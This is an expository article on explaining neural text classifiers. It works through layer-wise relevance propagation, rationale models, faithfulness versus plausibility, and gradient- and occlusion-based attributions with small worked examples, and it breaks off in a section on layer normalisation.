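# Explaining text classifiers by relevance propagation and sparse rationales

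## What it means to highlight the words behind a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail services use classifiers to keep spam out of inboxes, companies use them to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and cancer registries use them to code pathology reports by the organ in which a tumour began. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers therefore often explain a decision by highlighting the words in the text that led to it.

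A highlight is easy to read, but it is also easy to infer too much from it. If the word "superb" is highlighted in a film review, a reader may conclude that the model used the word, that the model would have decided otherwise without it, or that the word is a good reason to call the review positive. These are different claims, and one can be true while another is false.

### From words to a decision

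Suppose a classifier that separates positive from negative film reviews labels this one positive: "The acting is superb, but the plot is slow."

The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, while their example of a twelve-word German title comes to 27 tokens. The classifier then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so by the upper layers the vector for "slow" can also carry information about "plot" and "but".

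This mixing lets the model handle context, but it also makes the model hard to explain. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, point out that "good" affects a prediction quite differently when "not" comes before it. They add that even when "not" is absent, the model needs the surrounding words to establish its absence.

A small classification layer on top turns the final vectors into one number for each class, the score or logit. A score can be any real number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the classifier raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax:

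$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{s_{\text{pos}}} + e^{s_{\text{neg}}}}$$

If the film review scores 1.8 for the positive class and 0.6 for the negative class, the formula gives a probability of 0.77 for positive, and the classifier returns that label.

In simple classifiers, anyone can inspect the reasons for a score. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, work through logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a text by a learned weight and adds up the products. Their sample review calls a film "hokey" and its writing "second-rate" but the cast "great". With the weights they assume, three positive words add 7.5 to the score, two negative words subtract 10, the word "no" subtracts 1.2, three pronouns add 1.5, the length of the review adds 2.93 and a constant adds 0.1. The sum is 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70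 for the positive class. The reasons for this score are slightly odd. The negative words outweigh the positive ones, and the review is classified as positive only because of its pronouns and its length. Without the length term, the score would be −2.1.

BERT, which has roughly 100 million parameters, yields no such list. The problem remains despite the spread of large language models, which can label a text on instruction. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that BERT-family models are still more stable and have lower computing costs when the classes are fixed.

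### Two ways to obtain the words

Some methods take an existing classifier and compute a number for each word. Others change the classifier so that it has to pick out a few words before it can classify the text.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, took the after-the-fact route. They trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics and then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that until then had served mainly for images. It passes the score for one class back through the network, layer by layer, until each word holds a share of it. That share is the word's relevance, and the shares add up to the score:

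$$f(x) = \sum_t R_t$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of the class and $R_t$ is the relevance of the token at position $t$. For the film review, the score of 1.8 might divide into +2.4 for "superb", −0.8 for "slow", −0.3 for "but" and +0.5 for the remaining tokens together. The signs show that "superb" supports the positive class, while "slow" and "but" count against it. A token's sign also depends on the class being explained. Arras and colleagues found that, in a post about space, the word "ride" had strongly negative relevance for every displayed topic except motorcycles.

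Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a self-selecting classifier. Its explanation is a rationale, a subset of the words in the text that must be short and must suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. A selector $m_s$ takes the whole text $x$ and produces a mask $h$ of ones and zeros, which marks each word as kept or dropped. A predictor $m_p$ then classifies the text from the kept words alone, computing $m_p(h \odot x)$. Given a beer review with five stars for appearance, the model should select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". It learns to select such phrases from the ratings and from a penalty on long or scattered selections, without anyone marking the phrases in the training data.

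On the film review, a rationale model might keep "superb" and drop everything else. The result is tidier than a list of signed numbers, but it omits "slow", and a reader cannot tell whether that word factored into the selector's choice at all. Unlike relevance scores, the rationale guarantees that the predictor received no other words, although the selector received the entire review.

Brinner and Zarrieß also see a difference in purpose between developers of rationale models, who have mostly wanted explanations that are easy to read, and developers of after-the-fact methods, who have more often aimed for accuracy by mathematical measures.

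### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave these two aims the definitions that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They complained that researchers often conflated the two or did not state which one they were evaluating. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still starts from this distinction.

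Suppose a review site prints the reviewer's name under each review, and one reviewer, Dana Whitlock, wrote hundreds of the reviews in the training data and liked nearly everything. A model can then label her reviews correctly from her name alone. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Now suppose Whitlock writes that the acting is superb but the plot is slow. The model labels the review positive because of her name, but an explanation method highlights "superb". This convinces the reader, but the correct highlight would have been "Dana Whitlock", even though it would have looked absurd. The label stays positive if "superb" is replaced with "dreadful", but may well change if her name is replaced with a stranger's.

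Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. They then applied LIME, their explanation method, which deletes random groups of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting changes in output. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the message headers were removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead. The implausible highlights exposed a fault that the accuracy figure didn't show, and a method that favoured sensible-looking words would have missed it.

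Durrett's lecture slides, *Interpretability*, give the example of a model that adds up fixed word weights: −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". It gives "the movie was bad" a score of −2, correctly classifying it as negative. But the whole score comes from "the" and "movie", while "bad", the word a person would highlight, contributes nothing.

How much this matters depends on who acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A false but convincing explanation would be worse than an unconvincing one, because it would not put the judge on guard.

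Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether a highlight is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A highlight can also be useful without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task, since better-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the marks would have no connection with what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg say the claim that rationale models are "interpretable by design" must also be tested.

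However, they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful. An explanation loses information because it approximates the computation, so a determined critic will find an input on which almost any method fails. Judging methods by degree seems right, though, as they acknowledge, it leaves open how to measure that degree. Most researchers now measure it by deleting words and recording how the prediction changes.

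### Three questions about the same words

Plausibility and faithfulness are qualities of an explanation, but a reader looking at a highlighted word usually has a more concrete question in mind. The reader may want to know, among other things, which words the model used, which words would change the decision if removed, or which words justify the label to a person.

The computation a model performed determines which words it used. According to the figures above for the film review, the model used "superb", "slow" and "but", and two of these counted against the label it returned. A highlight that marks only the supporting words omits those two, even though the model used them. It is also not fully clear what counts as use. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of a model's reasoning process in the literature, only various tests for properties that a faithful explanation should have.

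Removing a word shows how the model treats a different text, and anyone who can run the model can test this. Durrett takes the sentence "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!", which a model calls negative with a probability of 0.97, and deletes one word at a time, a procedure called occlusion or leave-one-out. Without "not" the probability drops to 0.80; without "great" it rises to 0.99. Neither deletion changes the label, but this doesn't show that the model ignored "not", because "terrible" also supports the negative label and may be enough to produce it alone. When two words support the same label, removing either may have little effect even if the model used both. Deletion also produces sentences that few people would write, such as "The acting is, but the plot is slow", and the model's response to one may be a poor guide to how it processed the original.

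A person can justify a label without a model. Someone who had to defend the label "positive" would mark "superb", or perhaps "the acting is superb", but not Dana Whitlock's name. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) worked with 99,125 such highlights, which specialists had made on cancer pathology reports. The highlights average about 14 words, in reports that average close to 600. The specialists were checking the output of coding software. When they disagreed with its top-ranked diagnosis, they entered the correct one and marked the passages that supported it. These highlights are good reasons for the right label, but they cannot explain how the software decided, because it had chosen a different diagnosis. Metzner and colleagues therefore assume that the highlights are plausible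 and do not assume that they are faithful.

The three questions can have different answers, because use depends on the model's computation, removal on its output for altered texts, and justification on the reasons people accept. In Whitlock's case, the name is the answer to the questions about use and removal, and "superb" is the answer to the one about justification.

The follow-up paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists claims that people might read into a highlight and groups the reasonable ones under two headings. Some readers take the marked words for a summary that the model made with no answer in mind and then used to reach its decision. Others take them for evidence that the model gathered to support a decision it had already made. The same marked words fit both readings, so a reader has to know how the method produced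 them to tell which one applies.

Researchers can also conflate the questions. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate-speech detection, the rating instructions treat plausibility and faithfulness separately, but the faithfulness item covers both what probably influenced the prediction and whether removing the words would change it. The raters see only the text, the highlight and the predicted label. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right about human judgement, the raters' faithfulness scores measure how faithful a highlight looks, which is a form of plausibility.

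Deletion tests avoid that problem, but they do not answer every question about what a model uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations. It also reports that highlighted tokens can score high on faithfulness and still poorly indicate whether a model used the context it was given.

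## Relevance: dividing a classifier's score among its words

Relevance propagation addresses the question of which words a model used by giving each word a signed share of the class score. Bach and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2015, required the shares to keep the same total in every layer on the way down:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_t R_t$$

Here $k$ and $j$ index the units of two neighbouring layers, where a unit is one of the numbers a layer computes, and $t$ indexes the tokens. This requirement, called conservation, lets us read the final numbers as parts of a known total, but it does not determine how large each part should be.

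### Passing relevance through a layer

Networks consist largely of linear layers. A unit $j$ in such a layer multiplies the value $x_i$ of each unit below it by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products. The product $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and the basic propagation rule gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

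A linear layer usually feeds into a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged.

A network with three words and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand. Each input is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and here all three words are present:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(3\,\text{superb} - \text{slow}) = 2$$

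$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(\text{but} + \text{slow}) = 2$$

$$\text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2 = 2$$

The relevance at the output is the score, 2. Unit $h_1$ contributed 4 to it and $h_2$ contributed −2, so those are their relevances. The input to $h_1$ was 2, the sum of 3 from "superb" and −1 from "slow". "Superb" therefore receives 3/2 of the unit's relevance, which is 6, and "slow" receives −1/2 of it, which is −2. "But" and "slow" contributed equally to $h_2$, so each receives half of its relevance, which is −1. In total, "superb" has a relevance of 6, "but" has −1 and "slow" has −3, and these add up to the score of 2. The relevance of "superb" can be three times the score because the other two words have negative relevance.

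Most units also add a constant, the bias, which takes a share of the relevance. If a unit receives 3 and −1 from its inputs and 1 from its bias, a third of its relevance goes to the bias rather than to any word. For this reason *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states conservation only for networks without biases. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), which applies the method to text, assigns the biases their shares, so the tokens' relevances need not add up to the score. Arras and colleagues (2016) divided each bias equally among the unit's inputs, which restores the total but credits words with the bias's contribution.

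Division causes trouble when the contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, so the two inputs would receive 500 times and −499 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two multipliers shrink to 250 and −249.5. The stabiliser also absorbs some relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large value, 0.1, which damps the relevance passing through units with small sums and gives a smoother result. In the three-word network, a value of 0.1 would reduce the words' total relevance from 2 to 1.81. Arras and colleagues used 0.01 and divided the stabiliser among the inputs along with the bias, so no relevance was lost. If $\epsilon$ is very large in their version,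 every input receives the same share regardless of its contribution.

A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several values, and its relevance rule is winner-take-all, which gives all the relevance to the unit with the largest value. The text classifier that Arras and colleagues explained has 800 filters, each of which scans the text two words at a time, and its pooling layer keeps only the strongest response of each filter. Each filter's relevance therefore returns to a single pair of words.

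At the bottom of the network a word is a vector, with 300 numbers in this classifier, and each number receives its own relevance. The relevance of the word is the sum:

$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{300} R_{t,d}$$

Summing preserves the total, but it can hide positive and negative relevance that cancel out. If half of a word's vector holds a relevance of +5 and the other half −5, the word appears irrelevant even though it contributed heavily to the score in both directions.

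### What justifies one division over another

Many divisions satisfy conservation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two undesirable examples, one that gives every input an equal share and one that gives the entire score to the first input. In the three-word network, the first would assign 2/3 to each word, and the second would assign 2 to "superb" only because it comes first.
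Choosing the proportional rule, or any other rule, over these needs a justification beyond conservation.

Montavon and colleagues looked for that argument in calculus. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by using its slopes at that point. They expand the score around a root point, an input close to the actual one for which the score is zero, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. The score then splits into one term per input, namely the slope for that input times its distance from the root point. Finding a root point for a whole network is hard, so deep Taylor decomposition expands one unit at a time and passes the results down. Each way of choosing the root points yields a propagation rule, and rules that had been heuristic thereby acquire a derivation. For layers whose inputs cannot be negative, which includes any layer after a ReLU, the derivation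 yields the $z^+$ rule. It has the same form as the basic rule but counts only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^+_{i'j}} R_j$$

In the three-word network, this rule gives "superb" a relevance of 2 and the other words 0. The shares add up to the score and none is negative, as Montavon and colleagues wanted. They acknowledge that ruling out negative shares assumes the model found no contradictory evidence. This may be harmless for a picture of one object, but it is an odd assumption for a review that uses "but" to join praise and criticism.

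The derivation is also weaker than it looks. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, the result reduces to the slope times the distance from the root, which a much simpler method also computes. If the root points can vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the root points lie in the region around the input where the slopes are constant, which is where the expansion is valid. In a small random network, only 38.70% of them did under one of the common rules. The rules may still be useful, but experiments have to show that.

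### Gradients and occlusion

The simpler method is gradient times input. The gradient of the score for an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes very slightly. In the three-word network, the gradients are 6 for "superb", −1 for "but" and −3 for "slow". Every input is 1, so multiplying each gradient by its input leaves it unchanged, and the results are exactly the relevances.

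Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed why the numbers agree. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the score with respect to unit $j$, and suppose that every active unit in some layer has the relevance $R_j = x_j g_j$. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the score itself and the gradient is 1. With $\epsilon = 0$, the propagation rule then gives, for the layer below,

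$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j}\, x_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = x_i g_i$$

so the same relation holds there, and in every layer down to the words. The value $x_j$ cancels. An active ReLU has a slope of 1 and does not disturb the argument, an inactive one receives nothing under either method, and max-pooling sends the gradient to the winner just as it sends the relevance. The match therefore holds for networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, provided that $\epsilon$ is zero and the biases keep their own shares. Networks that multiply units together, as gates and attention do, need further rules.

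Because the small denominators also cancel, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing relevance as gradient times input and dropping the stabiliser $\epsilon$, whose value it considers somewhat arbitrary and a possible source of noise. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead prefers the epsilon rule because it differs from gradient times input when $\epsilon$ is not zero, and gradient times input is noisy in deep networks. Both papers could be right about their own networks, which is a reason to report the value of $\epsilon$.

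The two methods give different results with other activation functions. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the epsilon rule amounts to replacing the slope of each activation function $f$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$. For the tanh function at $z = 2$, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio is about 0.48, so the rule still passes relevance through a unit that hardly responds to small changes in its input. The sigmoid function outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so the ratio at $z = 0.01$ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance then concentrates on a few inputs and stops being meaningful.

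Arras and colleagues compared relevance with the squared gradient. In the three-word network the squares are 36, 1 and 9. They rank "slow" above "but", but squaring removes the signs, so the squares don't show that both words count against the class. Their sum, 46, measures how steep the score is and has no fixed relation to the score itself. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between steepness and contribution with two investments that grow by factors of 1.05 and 10. These factors are the gradients, so the next dollar would grow more in the second investment. But if an investor has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, they yield 1,050 and 100, and most of the final capital comes from the first.

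The same formulas give the occlusion values. Removing "superb" lowers the score by 4, to −2, so that word gets 4. Removing "but" raises the score to 3, and removing "slow" raises it to 5, so these words get −1 and −3.

| Method | superb | but | slow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, basic rule | 6 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Relevance, $z^+$ rule | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
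| Squared gradient | 36 | 1 | 9 | 46 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The occlusion values add up to 0 although the score is 2, because the procedure doesn't constrain their sum. They match the relevances for "but" and "slow" and differ for "superb". Ancona and colleagues express occlusion as the input times its average gradient between zero and its actual value, which explains the difference. While "superb" falls from 1 to 1/3, unit $h_1$ is active and the gradient is 6. Below 1/3, "slow" outweighs "superb", the ReLU outputs zero, and further reductions have no effect. The gradient is therefore 6 for two thirds of the range and 0 for the rest, so the average is 4. For the other two words, the gradient stays constant all the way to zero.

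The relevance of 6 measures how much the network used "superb" when it scored the full input, and the occlusion value of 4 measures how much the score drops when the word is removed. Without "superb" the score is −2, not the −4 a reader would get by subtracting the relevance from the original score. The two measures differ even in this network, which has only two hidden units.

Both answers treat zero as the neutral value, which for a word means a vector of zeros. Arras and colleagues also give this vector to words that the model does not know, so removing a word in their experiments is the same as replacing it with an unknown one. A different neutral value could produce different relevance scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many of these methods' known failures to choices that papers leave unstated, including the neutral value and any changes to the propagation rules.

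### When two words carry the same evidence

Relevance is harder to interpret when evidence is duplicated. Suppose a review praises both the acting and the music, a filter that detects praise responds with 1.0 to one passage and 0.9 to the other, and the classifier doubles the larger value to get a score of 2. Winner-take-all gives the passage about the acting a relevance of 2 and the passage about the music 0. Yet deleting the praise for the acting lowers the score only to 1.8, because the classifier then doubles the 0.9 from the other passage. If both responses were 1.0, the program would have to break the tie and give one passage all the relevance, even though deleting that passage would not change the score.

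Occlusion does no better here. When the two responses are equal, it gives both passages 0, although deleting both together would reduce the score to 0. Relevance at least shows that praise produced the score, but it doesn't show that the other passage could have produced it too. A reader who sees one passage highlighted and the other blank will probably conclude that the blank one was useless to the model. Whether the model "used" the losing passage depends partly on the definition, because the model compared that passage's value with the other's but did not pass it on.

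Redundancy is another reason to divide the score rather than the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues consider an input of 100 that raises a sigmoid's output from 0.5 to practically 1, so its contribution is 0.5. When a second input of 100 is added, the output can hardly rise further, and each input's contribution drops to 0.25, as if the evidence had weakened. Measured on the sum before the sigmoid, each input contributes 100 in both cases. They also point out a drawback of dividing the score. A word that adds the same amount to every class's score receives relevance for whichever class is being explained, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. To correct this, they suggest subtracting from each weight its average over the classes.

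In another of their examples, the inputs affect the output by switching a unit off. When both inputs are 0, a ReLU is active and the network outputs 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU is inactive and the output is 0.1. The inputs have lowered the output by 0.4, but their gradients are zero, so gradient times input assigns them zero relevance. The basic propagation rule does the same. Their own method, DeepLIFT, propagates differences from a reference input, which the user has to choose, and divides the −0.4 between the two inputs.

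### Relevance on twenty newsgroups

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, extended their first study of newsgroup posts by comparing convolutional networks, which scan short runs of words, with a linear classifier that weights each of 70,631 vocabulary words by its frequency. On the 7,532 test posts, the best network reached 80.19% accuracy and the linear model 80.10%. These accuracies are practically equal, so they cannot account for any difference between the models' explanations.

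The linear model and the network gave different explanations. When explaining the medicine class for a post about space travel, the linear model gave large relevances to "the", "is" and "of" and treated "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. The name "henry" was among its strongest words for the space topic. It occurs 201 times in the training posts, 79.1% of them in posts about space. The network gave relevance to fewer words, most of them related to the topic. It also gave relevance to words that the training posts do not contain, such as "weightlessness", because it started from word vectors learned on other text.

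To test the relevances, Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens by setting the words' vectors to zero. In posts that the network had classified correctly, they first deleted the words most relevant to the true class, and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked words by squared gradient or deleted them at random. In misclassified posts, they started with the words that counted most against the true class, and accuracy rose. Starting with the smallest squared gradients did worse here than random deletion, because those gradients belong to words with hardly any effect rather than a harmful one.

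This is good evidence that the signs of the relevances carry information. It is weaker evidence for propagation itself, since the competing method gave only unsigned scores. The experiment did not include gradient times input. Because the network consists of a convolution, a ReLU, max-pooling and a linear layer, that method would have given nearly the same numbers as propagation, apart from the shares of the biases and the stabiliser.

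The choice of method matters more when readers see more words. Relevance and squared gradients picked the same top word in 81.9% of 1,165 posts from three of the topics. They agreed on the top two words in 42.6% of the posts, the top three in 15.8% and the top four in 4.0%. Highlighting a single word per text therefore makes the two methods look interchangeable.

Arras and colleagues also proposed an explanatory power index for comparing models. For each post, they compute the relevances for the class that the model predicted and use them as weights to combine the word vectors into one summary vector. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels half of the summary vectors by looking up the most similar ones in the other half. The index is this classifier's accuracy with the best number of neighbours, averaged over ten random splits. The network scored 0.8076 and the linear model 0.7978, and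 they concluded that the network is more explainable.

The margin is small and significant only at the 0.10 level. It also depends on weighting each of the 300 components of a word vector separately. When each word gets a single relevance value, which is what a highlight displays, the network scores 0.7847, below the linear model.

A larger gap would still not show that the network's explanations are more faithful. The relevances are computed for the predicted class, so the summary vectors contain information about the prediction. A procedure that ignored the text and wrote the predicted class into the vector would let the nearest-neighbour classifier reproduce the model's labels, and would score about 0.80 for either model. The linear model's relevances are its weights times its inputs, so apart from the bias they show exactly how it computed the score. If it relied on "henry", then a highlight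 on "henry" is faithful and exposes a shortcut. The index is higher when relevances group posts by topic, which is useful for search or visualisation, but as a measure of explanation quality it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Rules that barely depend on the later layers

A more serious objection is that the explanations some propagation rules produce barely depend on the class being explained or the weights of the upper layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained the decisions of image classifiers, then changed the class to be explained or replaced the weights of the upper layers with random ones. Either change should alter the explanation, but with several popular rules it hardly did. For one photograph, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

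The cause is repeated averaging. Under the $z^+$ rule all shares are positive, so each layer mixes the relevance of the units above it. Take a network with two units in every layer, where each unit passes 0.7 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.3 to the other unit in that layer. One class starts with all its relevance on the left unit and another class with all of it on the right. After one layer the left unit holds 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for the other. After five layers it holds 0.505 and 0.495, so the two explanations are practically the same. In general, each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The upper layers, where the class is decided, can then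 change only the overall scale of a heatmap, and plotting programs remove that scale when they normalise the values.

Negative shares prevent this. If each unit in the example passes a share of 1.5 straight down and −0.5 to its neighbour, the explanations for the two classes move apart. After two layers, they are 2.5 and −1.5 for one class and −1.5 and 2.5 for the other. This growth may also explain why rules with strong negative shares tend to give noisy heatmaps.

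The objection applies to the $z^+$ rule, and so to deep Taylor decomposition and the related method Excitation Backprop. It also applies to the usual settings of the alpha-beta rule, which multiplies positive shares by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ this is the $z^+$ rule, and with the common values of 2 and 1 the explanations still converged. PatternAttribution's explanations also converged, while Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed for a different reason. The objection does not apply to DeepLIFT, or to the basic rule, because in ReLU networks that rule equals gradient times input. Some practitioners combine rules, with the basic rule in the top layers and an alpha-beta rule below. Sixt and colleagues found that with this combination in one image network, the choice of class could brighten or dim whole regions of the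 heatmap but did not change the details inside them. In a deeper network, they found that combining rules did not solve the problem.

The convergence does not undermine the newsgroup results, because Arras and colleagues used the epsilon rule on a shallow network. It would be a concern for a text classifier explained with the $z^+$ rule through many layers. Sixt and colleagues also expected it in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, but they did not measure it.

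Defenders of relevance propagation replied that the criticised rules perform well in practice. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests explanations on questions about pictures of simple objects, where the object each question refers to is known. On one measure of agreement with that object, relevance propagation averaged 0.72 and Excitation Backprop 0.69, against 0.53 for a method based on averaged gradients. The later journal version also suggested that the convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf then rebuilt the experiment and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed when the question changed, but not when they were computed for a wrong answer instead of the right one. In this network the question enters below the final layers, so a heatmap can highlight the right object without reflecting how the model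 chose its answer.

The other reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), criticised the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had developed relevance propagation, proved that an explanation made of pure noise gets the best possible score on the test, because noise never resembles other noise. They also argued that a faithful explanation should partly survive the randomisation of upper layers. An input that the lower layers ignore stays irrelevant however the upper layers change, and units with large values tend to dominate the output even when weights are random. In their deletion tests on images, several propagation rules and Guided Backpropagation beat gradient times input by a wide margin. They concluded that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that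 pass it.

That conclusion seems right, and it undermines any ranking by degree of change. But it does not answer the criticism of the $z^+$ rule in deep networks. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should affect its explanations, and shared low-level features can explain some similarity between the heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel, but hardly why they are nearly identical. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an interpretation that fits both sides' results, in which such heatmaps show which input information the network used but do not score the inputs. If so, they may still be informative, but they cannot show whether a word counted for or against a class. Users can test for this with little extra computation by explaining a second class and comparing the results.

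## Relevance through gates, attention and normalisation

The basic propagation rule divides the relevance of a sum among its terms. BERT and most other neural text classifiers also multiply and divide computed values by one another. A product has no such terms, so these networks need further rules, and researchers disagree about which ones to use.

### Dividing the credit for a product

Suppose a unit multiplies 0.9 by 2 and outputs 1.8. Setting either factor to zero would make the output zero, so occlusion gives each factor the full 1.8. Gradient times input does the same, because the slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. The two shares add up to 3.6, twice the output. A rule that conserves relevance has to halve this total, but the multiplication does not determine how to split the remaining 1.8 between the factors.

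The problem arises in recurrent networks. One common design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, controls what it retains with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the text, that multiplies another number, the signal. A gate near 1 lets the signal through and a gate near 0 blocks it. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the relevance $R$ of the product between a gate $g$ and a signal $s$:

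| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Shares for $g = 0.9$, $s = 2$, $R = 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | $R$ | 0 and 1.8 |
| Half each | $R/2$ | $R/2$ | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | 0.56 and 1.24 |

The proportional rule copies the basic rule for linear layers, but the network never adds the gate to the signal, and their sum can be close to zero. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.95, the product is −0.855 and the sum is −0.05. The gate then receives 15.39 and the signal −16.245, although neither number reflects how strongly the unit responded.

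Giving all the relevance to the signal avoids this, on the view that a gate only regulates content from elsewhere. But this rule gives no relevance to a word that acts only through the gate. In the phrase "barely great", for example, "great" might supply a signal of 2 while "barely" closes the gate to 0.1, for a score of 0.2. The signal rule gives "great" 0.2 and "barely" nothing. The half rule gives each word 0.1, so "barely" appears to support the positive class. Yet if the gate would be at 1 without "barely", deleting the word would raise the score to 2. None of the three rules gives "barely" the negative relevance that most readers would expect. Researchers have compared such rules on recurrent networks trained to do arithmetic, but the same choice arises in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

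### What attention and layer normalisation compute

A transformer mixes information between tokens by attention. For each token $j$, an attention head compares a vector called the query with a vector called the key for every token $i$. The comparison gives a number $q_{ij}$, the match. Softmax turns the matches into attention weights $p_{ij}$, just as it turns class scores into probabilities, and the head outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values:

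$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i$$

The attention weight $p_{ij}$ acts as a gate, and the value $v_i$ is the signal it gates. Unlike LSTM gates, attention weights can increase for one token only if they decrease for others. Queries, keys and values all come from the tokens' vectors through learned linear layers, so one token affects the output in several ways.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a deep network at a steady scale. It subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their standard deviation:

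$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, often about one millionth, prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the stabiliser in the epsilon rule. Some newer language models skip subtracting the mean and divide by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation.

### Relevance lost in normalisation

Doubling every value entering a normalisation layer also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. This is a problem for gradient times input, because its sum over all inputs equals the rate at which the score changes when all inputs are scaled up by the same factor, and here that rate is almost zero.

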